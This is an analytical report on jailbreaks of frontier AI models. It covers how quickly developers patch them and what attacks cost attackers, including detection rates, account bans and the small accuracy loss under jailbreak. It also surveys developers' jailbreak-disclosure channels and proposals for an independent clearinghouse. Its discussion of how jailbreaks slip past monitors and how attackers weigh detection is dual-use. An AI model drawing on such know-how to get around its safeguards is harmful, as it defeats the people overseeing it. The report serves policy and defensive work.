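If attackers could work as quickly as AISI did on GPT-5.6 Sol, even a two-day fix would leave them with a working jailbreak most of the time. Fast fixes are much more effective against people who need weeks for each search. They also help against those who rely on published jailbreaks, who must wait for someone else to find the next one.

There is little public information on how long fixes take. Anthropic announced Fable 5's new classifier 18 days after the government's directive, while the model was offline and the company was under heavy pressure to restore it. Anthropic can move staff when it needs to, and it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. But extra staff don't shorten the part of D before the developer knows about a jailbreak.

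### What attacks cost the attacker

An attacker who is detected can lose an account. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the chance of detection to 10% per request, and every detection leads to an immediate ban with no answer. Each account then yields nine answers on average, and a project that needs 200 answers uses up about 22 accounts. At a 1% chance of detection, the project needs only about two. Either number is small for a reseller with thousands of accounts, but 22 may deter an amateur who has to pass an identity check for each one.

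OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber activity and 94.8% of high-risk biology activity in a deliberately difficult set of examples. If its misses were independent, it would miss all three of an attacker's high-risk cyber requests 0.7% of the time. The misses are unlikely to be independent for an attacker with a jailbreak, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once will probably do so again. The figures are therefore better evidence of the risk of being caught for careless attackers than for skilled ones.

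Attackers also have to work out which answers are right. A jailbreak scores lower for capability gain on Anthropic's draft severity scale if it produces many different outputs and only an expert can tell which ones work. This is because the attacker still has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to replace.

The time and expertise needed to check a suggested method vary by field. If one method in ten works and a novice needs a week to test each, finding the right one takes about five and a half weeks on average. An expert might rule out most of the ten by reading them. In cybersecurity, an attacker can often run the code and see within seconds whether it works, so the need for expertise protects much less against hacking than against biological weapons.

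Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at its task, an effect that researchers at ETH Zurich call a "jailbreak tax". In the tests described earlier, losses ranged from almost nothing to 92% of the model's accuracy.

GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost no capability when jailbroken. With blocking switched off, OpenAI's best universal jailbreak lowered the model's CyberGym score only from 83.6% to 83.0%. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve its abilities on public tests of offensive hacking.

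Selection may explain some of the difference. OpenAI ran a very large search for the best jailbreak it could find, while an attacker with less time may have to accept one that damages the model's answers. Evaluators also have to deal with this damage, because they may dismiss a jailbreak that ruins the answers when a small change would have made it useful.

### How developers learn about jailbreaks

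Developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about. Their monitors find some, but a jailbreak that gets past every monitor is never flagged, so developers depend most on outside reports for the attacks that work best. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that most of the industry makes jailbreaks hard to report.

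They see three problems. Many developers have no official route for reporting jailbreaks. Where a route exists, non-disclosure agreements usually prevent the finder from telling governments, other developers or the public, even after a fix. Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, even though admitting to a serious jailbreak hurts their reputation.

The table gives the channels they describe, as of August 2026.

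| Developer | Where outsiders can report jailbreaks | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons-related | Bug bounty | Accepted entrants only, with a non-disclosure agreement that also covers fixed jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, cyber | Public programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne | Open to anyone and unpaid, with publication allowed once the timing is agreed |
| OpenAI, weapons-related | Bug bounty | Accepted entrants only, with all prompts and findings confidential |
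| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No place to describe the method and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | Outside the company's bug bounty |
| Meta | None described | Excluded from its vulnerability programme |

Anthropic's cyber programme comes closest to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, because researchers don't sign a non-disclosure agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the programme because the government had suspended Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. They would like the same terms for research on chemical and biological weapons jailbreaks, where mistakes could be at least as serious.

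They overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a weapons-related jailbreak, since Anthropic has a public form for universal jailbreaks in biology. Their worry about legal risk still applies to the form, because the usual legal protections for security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper's experience with SpaceXAI is the most troubling evidence in the article. In October 2025, he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him. But a researcher who gets no answer can't know whether the company acted, and may decide that publishing is the only way to force a fix.

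Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol partly supports both sides, since OpenAI could block the jailbreaks AISI reported but AISI kept finding more. Developers therefore have reason to accept reports while they do the long-term work.

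Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from answering reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record that a company knew about a danger could help victims prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no direct evidence that a developer has ignored a report for this reason.

They accept that publishing too early could do serious harm and that developers need some confidentiality. They propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Developers would also publish their grading criteria, take reports all year and let researchers warn governments and other affected companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an agreement for sharing such information among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the public can't see how much they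 use it.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once. It would also pay finders from a fund the developers supply and publish how long each fix took, which would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence on patching. FAR.AI tests models and might gain from such a system, but this work gives Gleave direct knowledge of how developers respond. He reports that personal contacts do not stop developers from disputing severity and setting their own timetables.

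The clearinghouse would create a risk because it would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for several companies' models. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has accepted a similar risk since 1988 by taking reports of software flaws, working with the affected companies on fixes and arranging when to publish. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, although developers don't have to respond to the reports.
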